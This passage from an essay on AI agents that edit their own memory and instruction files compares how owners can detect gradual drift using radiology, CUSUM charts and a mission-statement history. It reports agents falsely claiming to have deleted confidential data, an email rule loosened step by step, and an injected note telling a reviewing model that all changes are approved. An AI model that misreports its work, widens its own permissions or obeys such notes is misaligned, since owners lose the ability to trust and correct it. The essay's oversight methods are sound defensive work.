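(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

A ratio of 0 would mean that restoring the file fully reversed the shift in behaviour, and a ratio of 1 that it made no difference. About two-thirds of the shift remained. For thoroughness, the ratio is 0.94, so restoring the file had almost no effect on that measure.

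Tallam presents the test as preliminary. It used a small set of hand-written materials and one family of models, GPT-4.1, which was already old in 2026. Every average in the results is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be if the agent had answered each of the five questions once. Another run could easily give a ratio well above or below 0.68.

The experiment also didn't include an agent that kept its original description throughout, so it can't show where the remaining shift came from. The simulated user's messages asked for speed outright, and one asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness. An agent with its original description might have become just as hasty after storing those messages. If so, the edited description had no lasting effect of its own, and the agent was doing what its user had asked.

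Under either explanation, an owner who checked only the self-description would have seen exactly the approved text and been wrong about how the agent behaved. The owner would probably have found the reason by reading the notes as well.

Two reports from working systems describe similar mismatches, though neither includes a controlled test. Live in the Future relays a consultant's account, published by the magazine *CIO* in July 2026, of an agent that assisted with lending decisions. Staff adjusted its prompts, added a tool, upgraded the model and changed how it retried failed steps. People who looked at single decisions saw nothing wrong, but a comparison of many decisions showed that the agent was skipping the check on an applicant's income in 20% to 30% of cases. A review of the agent's instructions might have missed this too, since a new model can respond differently to the same text.

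The other comes from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that runs about a dozen agents. Takase's *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) argues that an agent imitates the notes it loads, so a long, rambling file leads to more long, rambling entries. One agent had gradually turned its status file into a list of the owner's corrections. It read this list at the start of every session, and the owner kept noticing that it was hesitant and defensive. Takase suspects that the file was causing the behaviour it recorded. Each entry in such a list could be accurate and harmless on its own, so a reviewer checking them one by one would have no reason to object.

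Written corrections do not always take effect either. Takase cites the MemConflict benchmark, in which six memory systems held both an outdated statement and its correction. None scored above 0.25 at recognising that the two conflicted. According to *Survival Rate*, a blog post about Hazel, the agent logged 73 fixes to its own behaviour and later judged that only eight still worked after 30 days, although all the entries were still in the file. This is another of the agent's reports about itself and deserves no more weight than the first. Still, an owner who adds a correction to the notes would be wise to delete the line it corrects and then watch what the agent does.

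### The owner and the laboratory reader

The readers in Glasgow who missed "cider" changing to "beer" are an imperfect model for an agent's owner. Some differences between them would make the owner more likely to notice a change, and others would make the owner less likely to.

| | Laboratory reader | Agent's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Length of text | Usually a few sentences | Up to thousands of words in several files |
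| Time between readings | Often half a second | Days, weeks or months |
| Type of change | One word replaced | Words, whole entries or whole files |
| Knowledge that text may change | Told in advance | Varies |
| Access to the earlier version | None | Exact, if someone saved it |

Length is the clearest disadvantage. In Takase's business, the files that nine of the agents loaded at every session ranged from 9 to 122 kilobytes. The largest would be roughly 20,000 words in English, or nearly an hour and a half of reading, and the first search missed it because it was in an unusual folder. After the business cut one agent's notes to 2 kilobytes, it found that a different file had grown to 66 kilobytes and mentioned 144 past sessions. An owner who reads the same file each month can miss a change in another.

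The time between readings also makes changes harder for the owner to notice, and an agent's fluent edits seldom contain the kind of error that proofreaders catch. Agents often rephrase passages for no particular reason, so new wording is a weak sign that the meaning has changed. Most of it is harmless, but the owner still has to check the meaning each time.

Owners vary more than laboratory readers in whether they expect a change. Someone who set up an OpenClaw agent may have read that the file is the agent's to change over time. Someone using an assistant their employer installed may not know that it keeps notes.

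The owner's main advantage is the saved copy, but only if they use it. An agent as busy as those in the February study would make 300 edits a month, which would take two and a half hours to review at 30 seconds each. An owner who adopted the agent to save time would find that a lot of work and be tempted to approve the edits in bulk. Figures on how often owners open these files, or approve an agent's requests without reading them, would be better evidence of real detection rates than any experiment with swapped words.

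*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collects users' accounts of delegated work that went wrong. One user had rolled back half of an agent's changes and redone the original fix by hand. So people do sometimes catch and reverse what an agent has done, at least when it gets in the way of a job they care about. These accounts come only from people who noticed a problem, so we can't tell from them how many others missed one. People also tend to notice a faulty fix when the program fails, whereas the line "Send routine email" can stay in a file for months with no visible effect.

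### The case for readable memory

Despite these difficulties, files that people can read are worth keeping and reviewing better. An agent could also learn by changing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's responses, but nobody can read a change to those numbers the way they read a sentence. Tallam, one of the more worried writers on self-modifying agents, still ranks the self-description as the easiest part to govern, because people can read it, compare versions and undo edits.

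Tallam expresses the ranking as a formula. The difficulty of governing one part of an agent is

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

where μ is how often the part changes, c how strongly it affects the rest of the agent, r how easily people can reverse a change, and o how easily they can observe one. The small constant stops the result from becoming infinite when nothing is observable. With the values Tallam chose, the self-description scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and weights 0.90. These inputs are illustrations, not measurements, but they make it possible to see what drives the result. Memory scores badly partly because Tallam rates it as hard to reverse, at 0.35. If it were as reversible as the self-description, at 0.95, its score would fall to about 0.05.

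Text-based drift could often be undone. In Tallam's experiment, only two sets of stored text had changed, so restoring the description and erasing the memory would have recreated the first condition exactly, where the style score was 2.0. The ratio of 0.68 measures what happens when an owner restores one file and leaves the rest. This result strongly supports saving all of an agent's files together, but it is much weaker evidence that text-based drift is hard to undo.

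Full restoration also discards anything useful the agent has learned since. Takase's business found that emptying a file could discard lasting lessons along with the clutter, so it now moves those lessons elsewhere first. It considers deletion safe because version control keeps every earlier state of the files.

Readable records helped in the other cases too. Researchers could reconstruct the attack on Ash because they had the full text of MEMORY.md from before and during it. Hazel's story, if true, became known because the agent could compare its file with earlier versions. If the same preferences had been stored in a model's weights, the researchers or the owner would have had to infer them from behaviour, which is slower and less certain.

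However, a record is reliable only if it is protected from alteration. The agents in the February study had unrestricted access to their machines, and an agent with that much access could alter its own version history as well as its notes. Readable text can also be false. Shapira and colleagues describe several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system contradicted it, including reports of deleting confidential information that was still accessible. An owner could read such a report in the notes, compare it with the previous version and see nothing wrong. The owner would have to check the mailbox to learn that a supposedly deleted email was still there.

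## Comparing with a fixed original instead of the last version

An owner who saves every version of an agent's files still has to decide which one to compare with the newest. The previous version is the most convenient because it leaves the fewest changes to read. Doctors with years of a patient's scans face the same decision, and some of their guidelines advise against comparing the newest scan with the one just before it.

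### The oldest scan on file

A lung nodule is a spot less than 30 mm across on a chest scan. Most are harmless, but one that keeps growing may be cancer. *The TSANZ Practical Guide for Clinicians* (Brims, McWilliams and colleagues, 2025) advises doctors in Australia and New Zealand to compare a nodule with every earlier scan available, particularly the oldest. Doctors who compare it only with the most recent earlier scan are likely to underestimate growth, especially if it has been slow or subtle. The guide also advises them to view the images side by side instead of relying on a written report.

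Measurement error is one reason to compare with an old scan, and it would apply even to a doctor with a perfect memory. The error in a nodule's diameter can reach 2 mm, so most guidelines count only an increase of more than 1.5 or 2 mm as growth. A nodule that widens by 1 mm a year stays below that threshold whenever it is compared with the previous year's scan. After three years, it is 3 mm wider than on the first scan, while the measurement error is no larger than before. According to *Aggressiveness-guided nodule management for lung cancer screening in Europe*, a set of European recommendations, estimates of growth rate have large margins of error when the interval is short or the nodule grows slowly.

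*Lung RADS 2022* (2022), the American College of Radiology's system for sorting lung-screening scans by risk, defines growth as an increase of more than 1.5 mm within 12 months, so a nodule that widens by 1 mm a year never counts as growing. Radiologists can still flag it under two other rules. If it is solid and was 5 mm wide at first, they move it to a higher risk category when it reaches 6 mm and again at 8 mm, however long that takes. They may also treat a solid nodule as very suspicious and refer the patient for further evaluation if it has grown over several screening scans, even if it never grew by more than 1.5 mm in a year.

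Radiologists may leave a slow-growing nodule of the hazy type called ground glass in the benign category until it changes in some other way, for example by developing a solid part. Similarly, an agent's owner could let a list of clients' preferences grow for years without concern, but compare the agent's permissions with the original whenever they grow at all.

### Growth that doctors found late

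Low-grade gliomas are slow-growing brain tumours that doctors may follow with MRI scans for years. In *Diagnosing growth in low-grade gliomas with and without longitudinal volume measurements*, Fathallah-Shaykh, DeAtkine and colleagues (2019) re-examined the scans of 34 patients in Alabama whose doctors had eventually reported growth. Software outlined the tumour on each scan and calculated its volume. It then looked for a significant change since a baseline scan, using only the scans available to doctors at the time. Seven physicians checked the results.

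The software found growth earlier in 29 of the 34 patients. In those patients, it detected growth a median of 14 months after the baseline, compared with 44 months in the original reports, and the tumours had grown by a median of 57% instead of 174%. It also found growth in 13 of another 22 patients whose tumours doctors had considered stable. One of those 13 patients then chose to have surgery, which revealed a more aggressive tumour. The surgeon could remove only part of it, and thought that all of it could have been removed when the software first detected growth.

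Fathallah-Shaykh and colleagues attribute the delays partly to doctors comparing each scan with the two or so before it, which let small changes add up without a fixed baseline. The researchers also mention that doctors were comparing flat images, which can hide growth in the third dimension. Even a tumour that grows equally in all directions is only about 40% wider after its volume has increased by 174%. The software both measured volume and used a fixed baseline, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. The physicians also saw the software's result before giving their own assessment, and agreed with it every time. The researchers leave open whether earlier detection helps patients live longer.

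In *Improving Screening Mammography Outcomes Through Comparison With Multiple Prior Mammograms* (2016), Hayward, Ray and colleagues analysed 46,288 screening mammograms from one centre. Radiologists recalled 7.8% of women for more tests when they had one earlier mammogram for comparison, and 6.3% when they had at least two. With at least two, they also found more cancers, 6.6 per 1,000 mammograms compared with 4.3. Improving both is notable because fewer false alarms usually mean more missed cancers.

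However, the women with several earlier mammograms were six years older on average than those with one, and their latest earlier mammogram was typically about a year more recent. Hayward and colleagues estimate that age explains about one of the 2.3 extra cancers per 1,000. Radiologists found only 25 cancers in the group with one earlier mammogram, so its detection rate is imprecise. The centre's screens showed the two most recent earlier examinations by default, so the study is better evidence for using several earlier versions than for using the oldest one.

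### Adding up small deviations

Factories measure their products repeatedly to check whether a machine has slipped out of adjustment. The readings vary even when the machine is fine. A common type of control chart compares each reading on its own with the target and signals if the difference is more than three standard deviations. One standard deviation is the typical size of the random variation. Small lasting shifts rarely produce such an extreme reading.

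In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the deviations up. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − target − k)

Here x_t is the latest reading, and k is an allowance subtracted each time so that ordinary variation does not build up. The total starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a long run of low readings cannot mask a later rise. When S_t exceeds a limit h, the chart signals a change. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts*, from the manual for a statistics program, calls k the reference value and h the decision interval. A second total can detect downward changes.

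Suppose k is 0.5 and h is 5, in standard deviations, and every reading is one standard deviation too high. No single reading would trigger an alarm on the ordinary chart, but the running total rises by 0.5 each time and passes 5 at the eleventh reading.

Real readings vary, so statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the average number of readings until an alarm. JMP publishes these figures for the two charts:

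| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Each reading judged alone | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |

For a shift of half a standard deviation, the CUSUM chart needs about a quarter as many readings and gives fewer false alarms. It could do better still, because the chart in the table is set for a shift twice as large. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect, which would be 0.25 here. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes detecting gradual shifts as the chart's main use.

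Both charts compare readings with a fixed target, so the ordinary chart does not have a shifting baseline. Its weakness is that it tests each reading separately. If the machine kept drifting, its readings would eventually be far enough from the target for the ordinary chart to signal too. A reviewer who compares each version of a file only with the previous one has neither a fixed target nor a running total.

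These run lengths are practical only when measurements are frequent. Measuring a machine every ten minutes produces 38 readings in a little over six hours. At one reading a month, 38 readings take more than three years and 155 take almost 13, which is too slow for supervising an agent. A saved text, however, has no random error in its wording, so a reviewer does not need dozens of copies to establish what the original permitted.

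### A mission statement in nine tax returns

Non-profit organisations in the United States describe their mission in a yearly tax return, and the tax authority can use the description when it judges whether they still deserve their tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, Willison (2026) collected the descriptions that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave for 2016 to 2024, from returns that were already public. Willison put them in a git repository so that readers could see every revision as a diff.

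| Year of the return | Wording or change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI aims to benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need for financial return. It wants to help the world build safe AI, spread the benefits widely and evenly, and share its plans openly. |
| 2018 | The passage about working in a larger community and sharing plans openly disappears. |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity". |
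| 2021 | OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself, where it had wanted to help the world build it. |
| 2022 | AI that "benefits humanity" becomes AI that "safely benefits humanity". |
| 2024 | One sentence remains: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." |

Someone who compared 2024 with 2023, a year with no changes, would have immediately seen the largest revision, which removed both the references to safety and the statement that OpenAI was unconstrained by a need for financial return. But they would not have learned that OpenAI had once promised to share its plans, because those words had been gone since 2018. They would also have missed the change from helping the world to building the technology itself.

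Comparing the 2016 and 2024 versions shows both losses, but it misses anything added and then removed in between, such as the word "safely". It also makes the change from "humanity as a whole" to "all of humanity" look like a simple rewording, although the statement had neither phrase for several years. A reader needs the first version to see what OpenAI stopped promising, and all the later ones to see when it stopped.

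The history helps expose a mistake about the baseline. Fortune (2026) reported that "safely" had appeared in every earlier return, but by Willison's record, OpenAI added the word in 2022, so only two returns contained it. Fortune treated a recent wording as the original. The earlier returns did mention safe AI, and the article's main point about safety stands. The history is a poor example of drift that escapes notice because it is gradual. Most of the text disappeared in a single step, and nobody tested what readers noticed. A shorter answer on a tax form is also weak evidence of a change in priorities.

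### The email rule measured both ways

Suppose each of the five edits to the email rule moved it one unit towards more freedom for the agent, and the reviewer objects to any difference greater than 3. As in the threshold model, the reviewer never objects if they compare each version with the previous one. If they compare each version with the original, they object at the fourth edit, when the rule becomes "Send email. Ask first if in doubt."

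A running total also passes the limit at the fourth edit if the reviewer enters the size of each edit as the reading, with a target of 0, a k of 0 and an h of 3. Raising k to 0.5, to allow for harmless tidying, delays the alarm until the seventh edit, but this rule has only five edits. With k at 1, the alarm never comes. Any allowance for small edits lets through drift that stays within the allowance at each reading. The American radiologists closed this gap with their extra rule for slow-growing solid nodules.

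A total also has to account for the direction of changes. If the agent adds an exception one month and removes it the next, the rule is back where it started, but a total that ignores direction would be 2. Repeated reversals would eventually trigger an alarm about a rule with no net change. Comparing the text with the original avoids this problem, but it also misses a permission that existed for a month and let the agent do something harmful.

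These calculations assume that someone can measure how far a rule has moved. Radiologists can measure change in millimetres, but the software that owners are most likely to use, a diff, measures changes in wording rather than in what the rule means.

### A diff marks wording

A diff cannot rank changes by importance. In 2022, OpenAI added both "safely" and the abbreviation "(AI)" to its statement, and the diff marks the two additions in the same way. The 2024 diff accurately marks the old statement as deleted and the new sentence as added, but readers have to work out for themselves which ideas the new sentence keeps.

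A small edit can change a rule's meaning more than a large one. Suppose a file contains the rule "The agent may send email that the owner has approved." Adding "not" before "approved" reverses the rule, but the diff highlights only one word. If the agent instead replaces "Always ask before sending email" with "Check with the owner every time, before any message goes out", the diff highlights most of the sentence, although the agent still has to ask. An alarm based on the number of changed words would be more likely to go off for the harmless edit.

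Comparing with a fixed original can make a single change harder to spot. After a year of rewording, a diff against the original highlights nearly everything, and an added "not" is one mark among hundreds. A diff against last month's version might show it alone. The owner therefore needs to compare with the recent version to find individual changes, and with the original to judge their combined effect.

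Software could also flag edits that add or remove certain words, such as "not", "never", "always", "must", "except" and "before". In the email rule, it would flag the first edit for adding "except", the second for removing "always", the third for removing "except" and the fourth for removing "before". It would miss the fifth edit, which removes the last reason to ask, because neither version contains any of these words.

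### Approving a new original

The first edit to the email rule was reasonable because the owner had approved every meeting confirmation without changes. An agent moves away from the original when it learns what its owner wants, as well as when it is going wrong. Once the difference passes the limit, a comparison with the original raises an alarm at every later review, and an owner who is content with the agent will soon ignore the alarms.

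The glioma study also had to allow for a legitimate change. Surgery makes a tumour smaller, so Fathallah-Shaykh and colleagues used the smallest volume after the operation as the baseline. This baseline changed because of a deliberate, dated intervention and then stayed fixed. A file's owner can do the same by reading the whole file, re-approving it, recording the decision and date, and keeping the old original alongside the new one.

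Re-approval can itself shift the baseline. If the owner approves a new original after every third edit, the difference from the latest approved version never exceeds 3, so the alarm never sounds, however much the rule has changed since the first original. The owner should therefore also compare each proposed original with the very first one, and write down what they have learned that justifies the whole difference. "No trouble so far" is a weak reason, and would have satisfied the managers of the space shuttle. "I have read 200 of these emails and would have sent them all" is a better one, although it covers only the kinds of email among those 200.

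Some rules may be too important for the agent to edit. An owner can keep these in a separate file that the agent can read but not change, as long as the agent can't alter the file's permissions. This prevents the wording of the rules from drifting, but the agent may still not follow them, because other text can influence it in the opposite direction, as stored memories did in Tallam's experiment after the original self-description was restored. For example, the agent may have a locked rule that requires the owner's permission for every email, and also a note that the owner is happy for thank-you notes to go out unchecked.

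A vague rule can also drift in meaning even when its wording is locked. The 40°F limit didn't resolve the debate before *Challenger*'s launch because people disagreed about what it covered. Similarly, if the rule is "Ask before sending anything important," the agent's notes could gradually narrow what counts as important. "Ask before sending any email that accepts a contract" leaves less room for reinterpretation. But the agent cannot improve a locked rule when circumstances change, so the owner has to remember to do it.

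### Questions for every version

Yes-or-no questions about particular cases, like the earlier ones about the five emails, avoid the main weakness of a diff because they test what a rule permits. They also make a saved original more useful. If a supplier complains in month six that the agent agreed to a price without authority, the owner can use a new question about prices to test version 0 and every version since, and find the edit that changed the answer.

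The questions are hard to choose. If an edit changes an agent's answer in one in ten of the situations it meets, twenty random questions have an 88% chance of including at least one affected situation. If the edit affects only one situation in a hundred, the chance is 18%. An owner who worries about rare but serious cases, such as contracts or deletions, has to think of those cases and write questions about them.

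It may also be unclear what a vague rule requires, such as whether "Ask first if in doubt" means the agent must ask about a contract. Two people who answer that question separately may disagree, and their disagreement is useful because it shows that the rule leaves the decision to the agent.

### Readers who have not seen the earlier versions

A new reader may still notice permissions that the owner has got used to, and mammogram readings give some idea of how much this helps. *A Review of Computer-Aided Breast Cancer Diagnosis Using Sequential Mammograms* describes an experiment in which three radiologists read 150 sets of images twice, once with the earlier mammogram and once without. They found an average of 40 cancers without the earlier mammogram and 37 with it, but their false alarm rate in cases without cancer was 13% without it and 4% with it.

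The difference of three cancers is small, but other research also suggests that an earlier image mainly helps readers dismiss harmless findings. *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists' observer performance?*, a review of published studies, reports that earlier mammograms reduced false alarms and recalls but did not improve cancer detection. In *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists*, radiologists correctly identified more cancers without earlier images than with earlier images from the same manufacturer's equipment. Perhaps an earlier image that looks much like the current one reassures them too easily.

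These results seem to conflict with those of Hayward and colleagues, whose radiologists found more cancers when they had more earlier mammograms. But Hayward's study compared having one earlier mammogram with having several, while the experiments compared having none with having some. Hayward's groups of women also differed in other ways. A single earlier image might reassure radiologists, while a longer series might show them a trend.

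For an agent's file, it may be safest for the new reader to start with the current version, without any history, and list everything surprising that it allows. The reader would then open the original. Many of the surprises would turn out to be old and deliberate, but the reader would have recorded them before seeing an earlier version that could make them seem normal. This method will probably produce many false alarms, especially if the reader knows nothing about the owner's business.

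### Planted changes

To estimate how many changes still get through despite these precautions, the owner can have someone else insert known changes into a copy of the file and count how many the reviewer finds. The test needs a copy because a permission planted in the live file would take effect the next time the agent loaded it.

Suppose the reviewer finds six of ten planted changes and three real ones. If real changes are as easy to find as planted ones, those three are about 60% of the total, so the reviewer has missed roughly two more. Ten planted changes give only a rough estimate, since finding six is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a reviewer who misses a quarter of such changes would still find all ten about one time in 18.

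The planted changes also have to resemble the ones reviewers need to catch. Planting spelling mistakes would mostly test proofreading. Testing whether a reviewer notices drift would require planting a series of small edits to one rule over several months and seeing whether the reviewer ever objects to the cumulative change. This would show whether the reviewer's practice of consulting the original is effective. Planted changes also give reviewers feedback on missed edits, which they otherwise seldom get, and can provide it the same day.

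### Comparison by a model

Radiologists compare a new scan with only the last few, partly because looking at all of them takes too long. A language model is less limited by time, so a file's owner could give it the original and current versions and ask for a list of everything that one version permits and the other forbids.

Brain scans again give a rough idea of how well such a division of labour might work. Fathallah-Shaykh, Sotoudeh and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing growth in low-grade gliomas with and without artificial intelligence-measured longitudinal volume*, applied a newer AI system, which outlines a tumour in seconds, to the same group of patients. When physicians reviewed and corrected its outlines, which usually took them a few minutes or less, the method detected growth a median of 21 months earlier than the original reports had. Without that review, it detected growth just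 as early but made more mistakes, reporting growth in four of 16 patients whose tumours or other abnormalities were stable and missing it in four of 48 whose tumours had grown.

The benefit of the physicians' review is hard to judge from these figures, because their corrected outlines served as the standard of truth, so the combined result of AI and physician was correct by definition. The researchers' affiliations also include MRIMath, which makes the system. Measuring a tumour is also a narrower task than deciding whether "in doubt" gives an agent more freedom than "important".

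A model that reviews an agent's file is vulnerable to prompt injection, unlike a scan. The file could, for example, contain a note to the reviewing model that the owner has already approved all changes. If the same model wrote the edits, it may also accept the reasons for them too easily. It is better to use a different model that cannot edit anything, and to give it the saved original rather than the agent's summary of it. The owner can test this model with the same planted changes used to test human reviewers, including a few that add only the word "not".
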